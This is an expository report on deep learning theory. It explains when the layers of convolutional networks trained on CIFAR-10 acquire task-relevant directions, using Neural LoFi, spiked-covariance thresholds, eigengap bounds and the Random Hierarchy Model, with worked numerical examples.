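# When the Layers of a Convolutional Network Learn Concepts, and How to Tell

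## What it means for a layer to learn a concept

A convolutional neural network is a program that classifies images by passing them through a sequence of layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, called its representation of the image, and the last layer produces an answer such as "ship" or "frog". Training adjusts the layers' weights until the answers fit the labels on a set of example images.

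Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) review the history of research into what layers learn in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. Visualisation work in 2014 found simple visual features in early layers and more complex patterns in later ones. Other groups found single units that responded to objects and other nameable things. Later work found that how selectively a unit responds to a concept is a poor guide to how much the task depends on that unit.

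Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering*, argue that a layer can find a given task-relevant pattern only once the training set is large enough. They estimate the required size using Neural Low-Degree Filtering (Neural LoFi), a simplified layer-by-layer model of training. One can test on real images whether different layers acquire their patterns at different training-set sizes, but only after defining what counts as acquiring a pattern.

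### CIFAR-10, and animals against vehicles

The main experiment runs on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* lists ten classes with 6,000 images each: airplane, automobile, ship, truck, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog and horse. The standard split reserves 10,000 images for testing, 1,000 per class, and leaves 50,000 for training. Every pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so each image consists of 3,072 numbers. The small images help because an experiment on training-set size has to be repeated on different subsets. Dandi and colleagues average theirs over 100 random draws.

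They also merge the ten classes into two, with 24,000 vehicles and 36,000 animals. A classifier that always answers "animal" is right 60% of the time, so the baseline is 60% rather than 50%. Each image's label is now a single number, +1 or −1, which keeps the algebra short. However, the merged task demands less of the network, which may never need a pattern that separates cats from dogs because both count as animals.

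### One image through the layers

A convolutional layer works on small patches of an image. Treating the whole image as one long list, such as the 3,072 numbers in a photograph of a ship, destroys its spatial structure, as Li, Adeli and colleagues (2025) warn in their Stanford lecture slides. A patch of 5 by 5 pixels in three colours holds 75 numbers, and a filter is a matching list of 75 weights. The layer multiplies each number by its matching weight and adds up the results. The total is high when the patch resembles the filter. For example, a filter with positive weights on blue and negative weights on red and green gives high totals on sky and water.

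The layer then slides the same filter across the whole photograph. In an example from Hacettepe University teaching slides, a 5 by 5 filter fits into a 32 by 32 image at 28 positions along each side, producing a 28 by 28 map. Adding a two-pixel border of zeros around the image, called padding, brings the map back to 32 by 32.

A layer has many filters, and each produces one map, or channel. The convolutional version of the experiment by Dandi and colleagues has 5,000 filters, with random weights that stay fixed. An activation function called ReLU then replaces every negative number in the maps with zero. Each of the 1,024 positions in the image now has 5,000 numbers, one per channel, which form the activation vector at that position.

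The second layer repeats the operation on the first layer's output. Its filters cover 5 by 5 blocks of activation vectors, so if the maps aren't shrunk in between, each number in the second layer depends on a 9 by 9 pixel region of the original photograph. Later layers can therefore respond to larger structures. At the end, a readout multiplies the last layer's numbers by weights and adds them up. If vehicles have the label +1, a total above zero means "vehicle" and one below zero means "animal".

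### Directions, covariance and eigenvectors

An activation vector can be examined one channel at a time or through a weighted mixture of channels. A direction is a set of channel weights whose squares add up to one. Projecting an activation vector onto a direction, by multiplying the two entry by entry and adding the products, gives a single number called a feature. A concept is a property of images that people can name, such as "has wheels". Some directions match a concept, but many do not.

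Suppose a layer has only two channels, A and B, and consider four images, with each channel's average already subtracted.

| Image | Label | Channel A | Channel B | Feature along (0.71, 0.71) | Feature along (0.71, −0.71) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | vehicle, +1 | 3 | 1 | 2.83 | 1.41 |
| 2 | animal, −1 | 1 | 3 | 2.83 | −1.41 |
| 3 | animal, −1 | −1 | −3 | −2.83 | 1.41 |
| 4 | vehicle, +1 | −3 | −1 | −2.83 | −1.41 |

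The covariance matrix shows how much each channel varies and how the channels vary together. Channel A's squared values are 9, 1, 1 and 9, which average 5. Channel B's squared values also average 5. The product of A and B is 3 for every image. The matrix therefore has the rows (5, 3) and (3, 5).

An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix stretches or shrinks without turning. Multiplying this matrix by (1, 1) gives (8, 8), eight times the original vector, so (1, 1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 8. Scaled to unit length, it is (0.71, 0.71). The other eigenvector is (0.71, −0.71), with eigenvalue 2. Multiplying by (1, 0) gives (5, 3), which points in a different direction, so channel A on its own is not an eigenvector. The eigenvalues are the average squares of the features in the table (2.83 squared is 8, and 1.41 squared is 2), so the images differ most along (0.71, 0.71).

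But that direction is useless for the task, because vehicles and animals both score 2.83 once and −2.83 once. Dandi and colleagues find directions that matter for the answer by multiplying each image's contribution to the matrix by the image's label before averaging. In the example, the rows become (4, 0) and (0, −4), and the eigenvectors are now the two channels themselves. Channel A responds strongly, with either sign, to vehicles and weakly to animals, and channel B does the reverse. The sign doesn't matter because the calculation squares the activations. Ignoring the sign makes sense for an edge filter, because swapping the dark and light sides of an edge flips the sign of the response but leaves the edge equally sharp.

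With 5,000 channels, the matrix has 5,000 rows. In a convolutional layer, the average runs over positions as well as images. Overlapping patches of one photograph share pixels and a label, so 1,024 positions provide far less information than 1,024 separate photographs. The relevant sample size is still the number of images.

Eigenvectors also depend on which images are in the sample. Leaving image 4 out of the covariance calculation, while keeping the same centre, tilts the leading eigenvector by about 12 degrees. The eigenvector overlap, which is the squared inner product of the old and new unit vectors, is 0.96, where 1 means the same direction up to sign and 0 means perpendicular. The tilt is small because the two eigenvalues, 8 and 2, are far apart. When eigenvalues are close together, a small change in the sample can rotate an eigenvector by a large angle.

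### Three senses of "emerge"

Writers on neural networks say that a feature "emerges" when they mean quite different things.

Saying that a layer learns a concept can mean that the concept emerges with depth, as an observer moves from the early layers of a trained network to the late ones. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) fitted a simple linear classifier, called a linear probe, to the frozen output of successive layers of ResNet-50, a network that others had trained on the large ImageNet collection. The probes' error fell from 94% after the first block they measured to 31% after the last, with almost no increases along the way. This shows that the classes are easier to separate with a linear classifier in later layers, but not when, or from how many images, any layer learned what it represents.

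To study emergence over training steps, researchers keep the data the same and take snapshots of the network as its weights change. Alain and Bengio describe a 2017 study by Raghu and colleagues that compared such snapshots with the finished network and found that early layers reached their final form well before later ones.

Measuring emergence with sample size means keeping the architecture and procedure fixed and repeating the whole calculation from scratch on 100 images, then 1,000, then 10,000. For example, Chiu, Chen and Ma (2022), in *Better May Not Be Fairer*, labelled the background colour of every CIFAR-10 test image by hand and found that only 168 of the 10,000 had red backgrounds. Of those, 147 showed an animal. A training set of 100 similar images would contain one or two with red backgrounds, too few to establish reliably that red goes with animals, however many steps the training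 takes.

Dandi and colleagues move between two of these meanings. They introduce their theory with the plateaus and sudden transitions that people observe during training, then derive a condition that depends on the number of images and not on training time. Their procedure, Neural LoFi, makes sample size easy to separate from training time because it computes its directions in one pass, with no training steps. The two are harder to separate in ordinary gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment that trains most networks. If every network makes the same number of passes through its data, doubling the images also doubles the steps. Dandi and colleagues kept the total number of steps constant in their own comparisons with gradient descent.

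### Recovered, decodable, used

"Learned" is just as ambiguous, and researchers use three standards for it. A direction is recovered if a new sample of the same size would give nearly the same direction. A concept is decodable if a linear classifier can predict it from the layer's activations. A concept is used if the network's output depends on it.

A feature for blue backgrounds would help a layer distinguish animals from vehicles. Chiu and colleagues counted blue backgrounds behind 1,745 of the 4,000 vehicles in the test set (44%) and 722 of the 6,000 animals (12%). Answering "vehicle" for every blue background and "animal" for everything else would be right about 70% of the time, ten percentage points better than always answering "animal".

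Recovery depends on the number of images. In a sample of 20, the expected number of blue backgrounds is three or four among the eight vehicles and one or two among the twelve animals, so a couple of unusual photographs could erase the difference. In a sample of 5,000, the expected numbers are about 872 and 361, and chance is very unlikely to reverse the difference. Even a direction that comes out the same in every sample might not represent "blue background". It might represent a mixture of blueness, brightness and smooth texture that has no name.

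The blue feature can be decodable before the network has learned anything from data. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, built synthetic images whose shapes, textures and colours varied independently, and found that colour was perfectly decodable from the last convolutional layer of a network with random weights. Training the network to classify shape or texture made colour harder to decode, though decoding accuracy stayed above chance. Finding blue with a probe in a trained CIFAR-10 network therefore shows little about the effect of training without a comparison to the same probe on an untrained copy.

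A concept can also be recovered and decodable but make no difference to the answer, for instance if the final readout gives it zero weight. Hu and colleagues distinguish more generally between information that an observer can decode and information that the computation uses. The usual way to tell them apart is to remove or change the information and observe the effect downstream. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, did this in a vision transformer, a different kind of image network, which they had trained to count black shapes. In its final layers, probes on the image patches that contained shapes decoded the count with over 90% accuracy, but replacing those activations with ones from an image with a different count left the answer unchanged. In the middle layers, the same replacement could change the answer even though probes there did poorly. These results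 show that information can be decodable without being used, and used where probes decode it poorly, but they come from one model on toy images and don't show how often either happens in convolutional networks.

Something similar holds for recovery and use. Many of the directions that a network relies on after training on 100 images may be accidental, and another 100 images would give it different ones.

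There is decent evidence that networks use backgrounds in general. Chiu and colleagues found that a standard network with high overall accuracy did much worse on certain background colours within classes such as airplane, bird and deer. They conclude that the network relies on background colour, which is plausible, but an airplane against green may also be harder to recognise because it is parked, half hidden or at an odd angle. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, avoided this problem by pasting objects cut from ImageNet photographs onto new backgrounds. Accuracy was 6 to 22 percentage points lower with a background from a random class than with one from the object's own class, depending on the network and its training data. Since the object was the same, the background must have influenced the answer. But because the swap changes pixels, it cannot show which layer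 or direction carries that influence.

A single concept, such as blue, may have two directions in a layer. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) distinguishes a decoding direction, which shows where in an image the concept is present, from an encoding direction, which shows how the prediction responds when the amount of the concept varies. A researcher who finds the decoding direction and then pushes activations along it could be testing the wrong vector.

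The question for CIFAR-10 is therefore whether the task-relevant directions of one layer settle at a different number of training images from those of another. The most direct test is to compute each layer's eigenvectors from a small sample, measure their overlap with reference eigenvectors from the largest available dataset, and repeat this at many sample sizes. Dandi and colleagues measure this overlap and call the resulting directions "concepts", in quotation marks, but high overlap establishes only recovery. Testing decodability requires probes on each layer at each sample size, with an untrained network for comparison, and testing use requires interventions on the same trained networks. If the second layer's overlap rises late, its directions may need more images in their own right, or they may settle only after the first layer's directions do, because the second layer works on the first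 layer's output.

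## Theory of when a direction rises above sampling noise

The number of images needed to find a direction depends on how far that direction stands out and on how many others could stand out by chance. Statisticians have an exact answer for one simple case, with no labels, no layers and only one direction to find. Neural LoFi extends this comparison of signal with noise to the layers of a network.

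### One planted direction

Suppose each data point is a list of d numbers from a Gaussian distribution. The variance is 1 in every direction except one, where it is 1 + t. Statisticians call this direction a spike, or a planted direction, and t is its strength. Principal component analysis (PCA) estimates the direction from n data points by taking the leading eigenvector of the sample covariance matrix.

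The quality of the estimate depends on t and on the ratio g = d/n. If d and n grow together at a fixed ratio and n is greater than d/t², the overlap between the leading sample eigenvector and the planted direction approaches

overlap = (1 − g/t²) / (1 + g/t).

If n is d/t² or less, the overlap approaches zero. *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) credits versions of these formulas to Johnstone and Lu, Nadler, and Paul. *Sparse PCA* (2024) states that below the threshold, the leading sample eigenvector is asymptotically orthogonal to the planted one, so PCA does no better than choosing a random direction.

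The change at n = d/t² is the Baik-Ben Arous-Péché (BBP) transition. Baik, Ben Arous and Péché proved a matching result about eigenvalues for complex Gaussian data in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*. The largest sample eigenvalue separates from the rest only if some true eigenvalue exceeds 1 + √g.

With d = 100, the formula gives these overlaps:

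| Data points (n) | Overlap for t = 0.5 | Overlap for t = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0 | 0 |
| 800 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 1,600 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 4,000 | 0.86 | 0.55 |
| 16,000 | 0.96 | 0.88 |

The threshold is 400 data points for t = 0.5 and 1,600 for t = 0.25. Halving the strength t quadruples the threshold because the threshold is inversely proportional to t². Above the threshold, the estimate improves only gradually. For t = 0.5, the overlap is 0.40 at twice the threshold and 0.86 at ten times the threshold.

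The threshold exists because PCA uses the data to choose its direction. Suppose there are 400 data points in 100 dimensions with nothing planted, and the true variance is 1 in every direction. The sample variance in a direction chosen beforehand is typically within about 0.07 of 1, but the largest sample variance among all directions is close to (1 + √g)², which is 2.25. Noise also inflates the planted direction's eigenvalue, to (1 + t)(1 + g/t). For t = 0.5 and n = 400, this is also 2.25, so the planted direction only equals the largest variance from noise alone. Its eigenvalue is slightly larger than that noise maximum at n = 800 (1.88 against 1.83) and clearly larger at n = 4,000 (1.58 against 1.34).

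*Finite sample approximation results for principal component analysis* (2009) locates the transition approximately, without the exact formulas, by finding where the signal's eigenvalue is about as large as the norm of the noise matrix, which is the most that matrix can stretch any unit vector. This estimate scales correctly with the dimension, the sample size and the noise level, and is off only by a constant factor. Neural LoFi's emergence criterion uses the same kind of comparison.

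The formula describes a limit. In a finite sample, the overlap rises gradually around the threshold instead of having a sharp corner there, and with d = 100, even a random direction has an average overlap of 0.01 with the planted one. The Gaussian assumption matters less than one might expect, because *Notes on asymptotics of sample eigenstructure for spiked covariance models* (2018) treats the overlap under conditions on the data's fourth moments instead.

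The accuracy of the estimate depends heavily on the dimension d. *A Guide for Sparse PCA* gives the same formula in another notation and points out that the estimate converges to the true direction only if d/n goes to zero. For a layer with 5,000 channels and a training set of 50,000 images, g = d/n = 0.1. If all the other directions had variance 1, a direction with variance 2 would reach an overlap of only 0.82. But real activations vary far more in some directions than in others, so the number of channels is a poor measure of how many directions interfere with the estimate.

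### Neural LoFi, layer by layer

PCA looks for directions with high variance, whereas a classifier needs directions whose activations go with the label. Neural LoFi, as Dandi and colleagues define it, looks for such directions in one layer after another:

1. Subtract the average label from every label. On the animals-against-vehicles task the labels +1 and −1 average −0.2, so a vehicle's label becomes 1.2 and an animal's becomes −0.8.
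2. Form the label-weighted moment matrix, the average of the label times the activation vector's outer product with itself. In the first layer, the activation vector is the input itself.
3. Keep the eigenvectors with the largest absolute eigenvalues, and project the activations onto them. This step, the filter, reduces thousands of numbers per image to a much shorter list of features.
4. Multiply the features by a fixed matrix of random Gaussian numbers and apply a nonlinear activation function. This step, the lift, turns the short list back into a long activation vector, which is the next layer's input.
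5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each layer, then fit a linear or logistic readout to the last layer's activations.

The procedure also keeps one direction from a simpler average, that of the label times the activation vector. This direction captures any correlation between the label and the activations themselves, rather than their squares. Dandi and colleagues left it out of some experiments because the eigenvectors seemed to be enough.

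Centring the labels gives vehicles, which are 40% of the images, the label 1.2, and animals, which are 60%, the label −0.8. Each class's share of the images times its label has absolute value 0.48, so the matrix equals 0.48 times the difference between the vehicles' average outer product and the animals'. Its eigenvectors are the directions in which the average squared activation differs most between the classes. An eigenvalue is positive when vehicles have the larger average and negative when animals do. Both kinds are useful for classification, so the procedure ranks eigenvalues by absolute size.

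As a small example with a known answer, suppose the input is independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1, and the label is the product of two of them, x₁x₂. Neither number predicts the label on its own. The label-weighted matrix has only two nonzero entries, the ones that pair x₁ with x₂, and both equal 1. Its only nonzero eigenvalues are 1, which gives the feature (x₁ + x₂)/√2, and −1, which gives (x₁ − x₂)/√2. The first feature squared minus the second squared, divided by 2, equals x₁x₂, so these two features are enough for the readout to compute the label.

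The lift supplies the nonlinearity that lets the second layer find squares and products of nonlinear functions of the features that the first layer found. Without it, the second layer would receive only weighted sums of those features. A single filter detects products of two pixels, so it cannot detect a pattern that involves the product of four, but two filters in a row may be able to. Dandi and colleagues call this low-degree compositionality and analyse it in a hierarchical toy model.

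Because the lift is random, a different random matrix would produce different channels, so the entries of a second-layer eigenvector have no fixed meaning. Second-layer eigenvectors from two samples are therefore comparable only if both calculations use the same random matrices. However, Dandi and colleagues prove that, for a fixed training set, as the layers widen, the features approach limits that don't depend on the random matrices, provided that the selected eigenvalues are well separated from the others.

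In a convolutional layer with s positions per image, the matrix becomes

C = (1/ns) × the sum, over images and positions, of label × activation vector × its transpose.

For a given direction, each image contributes its label times the direction's mean squared response over all positions, so a wheel in the left half of a photograph counts as much as one in the right half. The filter therefore reflects what tends to appear in vehicle or animal photographs regardless of position, although the layer's output maps still record the location.

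### How gradient descent leads to the same matrix

To connect Neural LoFi with ordinary training, Dandi and colleagues study a network that starts with very small weights. Each layer's weights are far smaller than those of the layer below, and the final readout has the smallest weights. Gradient descent on the squared error trains the layers one at a time, from the bottom up.

Each training step changes a neuron's incoming weights by an average over images. For each image, the calculation multiplies the activation vector from the layer below by the error (the label minus the network's output), by the neuron's effect on the output, and by the slope of the activation function at the neuron's current input. Tiny weights simplify all of these numbers:

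- The output is close to zero, so the error is close to the label.
- The layers above are still at their initial values, so the neuron's effect on the output is nearly the same number, a, for every image.
- The neuron's input is small, so the slope is close to c₀ + c₁ × input, where c₀ and c₁ are the activation function's first and second derivatives at zero.

The change in the weight vector w is then approximately

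η a (c₀u + c₁Cw),

where η is the step size, u is the average of the label times the activation vector, and C is the label-weighted moment matrix.

The u term pushes every neuron along the same line. The C term multiplies the part of w along each eigenvector by that eigenvector's eigenvalue, so over many steps each part grows or shrinks exponentially. With eigenvalues of 0.3 and 0.1, the part along the first eigenvector grows eightfold while the part along the second doubles. The number a is positive for some neurons and negative for others, so the parts along eigenvectors with large positive eigenvalues grow in some neurons, and those with large negative eigenvalues grow in others. Each neuron ends up with its own mixture of the amplified directions because its initial weights were random. Neural LoFi replaces the uneven growth with a filter and the random mixtures with a random lift.

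The proof covers only the start of each layer's training. If a layer's initial weights have size α, over this period the u term moves them by an amount of order α and the C term by an amount of order α². The terms that the approximation discards add up to order α³ at most. For α = 0.01, ignoring constants, these amounts are 0.01, 0.0001 and at most 0.000001. The C term is much larger than the discarded terms, but it has barely begun to favour one eigenvector over another. Keeping the top eigenvectors and deleting the rest therefore goes well beyond the proof. Dandi and colleagues acknowledge this and present the regime as a hypothesis about how deep networks learn.

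The proof also requires an activation function with three continuous derivatives, which ReLU doesn't have because of its corner at zero. Dandi and colleagues give another argument that doesn't need each layer to be far smaller than the last. It splits the gradient into contributions from polynomials of increasing degree. If a representation has m independent coordinates, there are roughly mᵏ independent polynomials of degree k, so a random initial direction typically has a squared overlap of only about 1/mᵏ with the one that matters. For m = 100, that is one in a hundred for degree one and one in ten thousand for degree two. This scaling is an assumption about the data, not a theorem. They measured the corresponding correlations on CIFAR-10 and found that they fell with degree, which is consistent with the assumption.

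Higher-order patterns are the most obvious omission. If the label in the Gaussian example were x₁x₂x₃, the product of three inputs, every entry of the true label-weighted matrix would be zero, and so would u. More images would not help, because there would be no signal for the filter to learn from. A network trained for longer might still learn the pattern through the terms that Neural LoFi discards.

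Neural LoFi also leaves out the network's own output by using the label in place of the error. This approximation is accurate while the output is near zero, but becomes less accurate as the network starts to fit the data. The next term in the expansion subtracts a multiple of the ordinary covariance matrix from C, which penalises directions with high variance. Dandi and colleagues describe a corrected version that partly equalises the variances before computing eigenvectors.

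For this report, the theory's most important omission is the influence of later layers on earlier ones. In ordinary training, all the layers change together. Once an upper layer has learned something, a lower neuron's effect on the output is no longer the same for every image, so the label-weighted average that trains the neuron changes too. Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues (2026), in *Neural LoFi with Backward Coupling*, add this feedback to the procedure and construct a case in which it reveals lower-layer directions that the original matrix cannot detect. The original theory's thresholds therefore apply to learning from the bottom up, and a jointly trained network could find some directions that the theory rules out.

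### The noise floor and the emergence threshold

If we choose one direction in a layer before looking at the data and call its feature φ, the direction's true correlation with the label is the average of label × φ² over all possible images. (We use "correlation" loosely, since this average isn't scaled to lie between −1 and 1.) Estimating the average from a sample of n images gives an error of about r/√n, where r is the typical size of φ².

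Neural LoFi, like PCA, chooses its direction after looking at the data. It takes the direction with the largest absolute correlation in the sample, so the noise floor is the largest error among all the candidate directions. Searching through D independent directions raises this floor by a factor of about √D, to about r√(D/n).

Dandi and colleagues say that a direction emerges when its true correlation, ρ, is well above the noise floor. Below that point, the leading sample eigenvector mostly reflects noise. Setting ρ equal to r√(D/n) and solving for n gives the emergence threshold:

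n ≈ (r/ρ)² D(r).

D(r) is the effective dimension, a soft count of the competing directions. To calculate it, take the layer's ordinary second-moment matrix, which leaves out the labels, and remove the directions that the procedure has already found. If the remaining eigenvalues are λ₁, λ₂ and so on, then

D(r) = λ₁/(λ₁ + r) + λ₂/(λ₂ + r) + …

A direction counts toward D(r) as almost 1 if its variance is far above r, one half if its variance equals r, and almost 0 if its variance is far below r. The scale r is the value that maximizes r√D(r) without exceeding the largest eigenvalue, and it is the scale at which chance produces the largest errors.

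Suppose a layer has 100 directions, all with variance 1. The quantity r√D(r) increases with r, so the best choice is the maximum, r = 1. Each direction then counts as one half and D is 50, which gives n ≈ 50/ρ². A direction with a true correlation of 0.1 rises above the noise at about 5,000 images. Halving the correlation to 0.05 quadruples the threshold to 20,000, and halving it again raises the threshold to 80,000, more images than CIFAR-10 contains. If the variances were λ instead of 1, the threshold would be 50(λ/ρ)², so it depends only on the ratio of correlation to variance. This is half the BBP threshold d/t², with d = 100 and t = ρ/λ.

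When the variances are unequal, the effective dimension can be much smaller than the number of channels. With 10 directions of variance 1 and 1,000 of variance 0.01, the best scale is again r = 1. The 10 strong directions contribute 5 to D and the 1,000 weak ones contribute about 9.9, so D is about 15, compared with 1,010 directions in total.

The same example shows why the order of discovery matters. Suppose all 10 strong directions are relevant to the task and the procedure has already found and removed them. Only the weak directions remain, so r drops to 0.01 and D rises to 500. The noise floor, r√(D/n), is now about 17 times lower. A weak direction with a correlation of 0.001 rises above it at about 50,000 images, compared with about 15 million if the strong directions were still present. If the strong directions were irrelevant to the task, the procedure could not reliably find and remove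 them, and their chance correlations would continue to hide the weak one.

These thresholds are order-of-magnitude estimates, because the theorem leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. If the predicted threshold is 5,000, the visible rise could occur at 2,000 or at 30,000. Ratios between thresholds should be more reliable than the thresholds themselves, as long as the missing factors are similar for the directions and layers being compared.

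The theorem requires bounded labels, which a two-class task always has, and activation vectors of bounded length. A more demanding condition is hypercontractivity, which limits how rarely a feature can be active. For every feature in the relevant space, the fourth root of its average fourth power must be at most a constant H times its root mean square. A Gaussian feature meets this condition with H of about 1.3.

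Suppose instead that a feature has the same nonzero value on the 1.7% of CIFAR-10 test images with red backgrounds and is zero on the rest. Such a feature requires H to be about 2.8. The theorem's noise floor grows with H², so the number of images needed grows with H⁴, which is 3 for the Gaussian feature and about 60 for the red one. The simple formula leaves out this factor, along with other constants, so rare concepts could emerge much later than it suggests. Dandi and colleagues note that hypercontractivity holds for some standard families of polynomials, but it remains an assumption for the features of a real image network.

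The theorem's most important condition for comparing layers is that the earlier layers are fixed. The second-layer threshold is the number of images needed to find a direction in a given first-layer representation, and it excludes the images needed to learn that representation. If the second layer's threshold is 3,000 images but the first layer's filters are still mostly noise at 3,000, the second-layer direction may appear only later, or the second layer may find something else. Using the same images for both layers adds a complication, because the first layer's output then already depends on their labels.

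Finally, the calculation gives only an upper limit on the noise. A signal with ρ well above that limit is strong enough, but a direction with ρ below it may still emerge because the actual noise may be lower. The BBP result is stronger in this respect, because it proves that PCA succeeds above the threshold and fails below it. Dandi and colleagues report that their criterion gives the known sample sizes in solvable hierarchical models, and they test it on CIFAR-10 by comparing the predicted thresholds with measured overlaps.

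### Eigengaps and nearly equal eigenvalues

A direction's correlation can be far above the noise floor while the direction itself remains uncertain. Suppose two perpendicular directions have true correlations of exactly 0.10. Then every direction in the plane they span is also an eigenvector with a correlation of 0.10, and sampling noise determines which ones the calculation returns. If the correlations are 0.10 and 0.09, the true eigenvectors are unique, but a small error can still rotate them by a large angle.

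The distance from an eigenvalue to its nearest neighbour is called the eigengap. The Davis-Kahan theorem, published in 1970, uses it to limit how far an eigenvector can rotate. The original version involves a mixture of true and sample eigenvalues. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, derive a version that needs only the true ones:

sine of the angle ≤ 2 × error / eigengap.

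The error here is the operator norm of the difference between the sample matrix and the true one, which is the most the difference can stretch any unit vector. For the label-weighted moment matrix, this error equals the noise floor before the procedure removes any directions. Emergence therefore requires the noise floor to be small compared with the correlation, while the Davis-Kahan guarantee for a single eigenvector requires it to be small compared with the eigengap. Since the overlap is 1 minus the squared sine, the bound also gives a minimum overlap.

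The bound is loose for the four-image example in the previous section. The covariance matrix has eigenvalues 8 and 2, so the eigengap is 6, and leaving out image 4 changes the matrix by 1.33 in operator norm. The bound therefore limits the sine of the rotation angle to 0.44, which means an angle of at most about 26 degrees and an overlap of at least 0.80. The actual angle is 12 degrees and the overlap is 0.96. Yu and colleagues give an example in which the true angle is half of what the bound allows, and another in which the bound is exact.

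When eigenvalues are close together, the theorem can be applied to the space their eigenvectors span. *Spectral clustering and the high-dimensional stochastic blockmodel* (2010) explains that the original theorem is about such subspaces to avoid the problem of repeated eigenvalues. If the true eigenvalues are 0.10 and 0.09, with all the others at zero, and the sampling error is 0.005, then the eigengap for the leading eigenvector is 0.01 and the bound on the sine is 1, which rules nothing out. For the pair, the relevant gap is the distance from 0.09 to zero. The version for subspaces then guarantees a subspace overlap of at least 0.98, so the sample determines the plane accurately even though the bound gives no information about the directions within it.

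Dandi and colleagues take the same approach in their proof that features converge as layers get wider. They prove that an individual feature converges if its eigenvalue is isolated, but for a cluster of eigenvalues they prove convergence only for the projection onto the cluster's joint subspace, where the choice of axes is arbitrary.

The bound describes the worst possible error, and random sampling errors usually cause less mixing. How much two eigenvectors mix depends mainly on one entry of the error matrix, which has a typical size of r/√n and doesn't grow with the number of competing directions. If two of the 100 directions of variance 1 in the earlier layer have correlations of 0.10 and 0.09, both reach their emergence thresholds by about 6,000 images. The typical error entry is then 0.013, which is larger than the gap of 0.01 between the correlations. Mixing of that size alone would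 reduce each direction's overlap to about 0.7. With 60,000 images, the typical entry is 0.004 and the overlap is about 0.9.

An individual overlap curve can therefore rise late either because the direction is weakly related to the label or because it has a close neighbour. Computing the overlap for the joint subspace distinguishes the two cases. If the pair's subspace overlap is high while the individual overlaps are low, there is enough data to identify the plane that the two directions span, but not the individual directions within it.

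Ranking eigenvectors by the absolute size of their eigenvalues can make stable directions look unstable. In the four-image example, the label-weighted matrix had eigenvalues 4, for channel A, and −4, for channel B. The gap of 8 keeps the eigenvectors stable, but the eigenvalues are tied in absolute value, so leaving out one image can change which direction ranks first. If the labels stay at +1 and −1, channel B's direction ranks first when image 4, a vehicle, is left out, and channel A's ranks first when image 2, an animal, is left out. Both eigenvectors stay within about 7 degrees of the channels in each sample, but the overlap between the two top-ranked directions is only 0.06 because one is channel B's and the other is channel A's.

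## Solvable models of whether layers learn together or in turn

Nobody knows the true features of a photograph, so it is hard to check whether a network has found them. Researchers also study artificial tasks whose hidden features they chose, and measure how many examples each layer needs to learn its part. In some of these tasks all the layers learn at the same training-set size, while in others the early layers need less data than the late ones.

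Two numbers explain much of the disagreement: N₁, the number of examples needed to find the first layer's features, and N₂, the number needed to find the second layer's features once the first layer's are known. If N₂ is smaller than N₁, both sets of features appear at about N₁ examples, because the second layer's features can't be found before the first layer's. If N₂ is larger, the first layer's features appear at N₁ and the second layer's at N₂. In some tasks, though, a learner can't find either layer's features without the other's, so both appear at once.

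### The Random Hierarchy Model

Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023) built the Random Hierarchy Model, which generates strings of symbols in place of images, in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*. The generator replaces a class label with s high-level features, then replaces each of those with s lower-level features, and so on for L levels, which produces a string of sᴸ symbols. In a picture, the high-level features might be a face, a body and a background, and the final symbols would be edges. At each replacement, the generator picks at random one of m equivalent groups of features, called synonyms.

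As a small example, take two levels, two features per group and two synonyms. The label "vehicle" becomes AB or BC, and "animal" becomes BA or CB. Each letter then becomes one of two pairs of digits:

| Letter | Synonyms | Share of vehicles among strings that begin with this pair |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12 or 31 | 100% |
| B | 11 or 23 | 50% |
| C | 22 or 33 | 0% |

A vehicle might be written as 1223 (A as 12, B as 23) or as 1133 (B as 11, C as 33). There are 16 possible strings, eight per class. No pair of digits belongs to two letters, so a string always determines its label.

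A learner can solve the task by working backwards. It replaces each pair of digits with the letter it stands for, so 12 and 31 both become A, which leaves two letters instead of four digits. To do this, it has to discover which pairs are synonyms. It can find them by counting how often each pair occurs with each class, because synonyms have the same class frequencies, as the last column of the table shows.

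Cagnetta and colleagues choose the rules at random, so in a typical task each group of synonyms has its own pattern of class frequencies. The number of examples needed to see these patterns comes from comparing signal with noise, as in Neural LoFi's emergence criterion:

- **Signal.** Fix a class and a position in the string. Generating the symbols at that position takes L choices among m options, so there are mᴸ ways to do it. They lead to mv different groups of symbols, where v is the number of features in each level's vocabulary. Each group therefore arises in mᴸ/(mv) ways on average. If the choices were independent, this number would vary between groups by a relative amount of about 1/√(mᴸ/(mv)).
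- **Noise.** With n training examples and n_c classes, about n/(n_c mv) examples belong to the chosen class and have a given group at the chosen position. The relative sampling error in that count is about 1/√(n/(n_c mv)).

The two are equal when

n = n_c mᴸ.

The vocabulary size v cancels. With eight classes, eight synonyms, eight features per vocabulary and three levels, each group arises in 512/64 = 8 ways, so the signal is about 1/√8, or 35%. The formula gives 8 × 8³ = 4,096 examples. With that many, a given group appears in about eight examples of each class, so the sampling error is also 35%.

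Gradient descent computes much the same count. Cagnetta and colleagues calculated the effect of one training step on a two-layer network whose input is a single group of symbols. The step changes a hidden unit's response to that group by a weighted sum over the classes. Each term is the group's count in that class minus the count expected if the group were spread evenly over all classes. Synonyms have the same true counts, so with enough data the hidden units respond to them identically.

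The formula describes networks trained by gradient descent, and other methods can need fewer examples. A clustering method that compares whole patterns of responses needs only about √n_c × mᴸ examples, or about 1,450 here. Whether ordinary training of a deep network can do as well is an open question.

### Invariance in every layer at once

To find out when a layer has merged synonyms, Cagnetta and colleagues define its synonymic sensitivity:

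sensitivity = (average squared change in the layer's activations when synonyms are swapped) / (average squared difference between its activations for two random strings).

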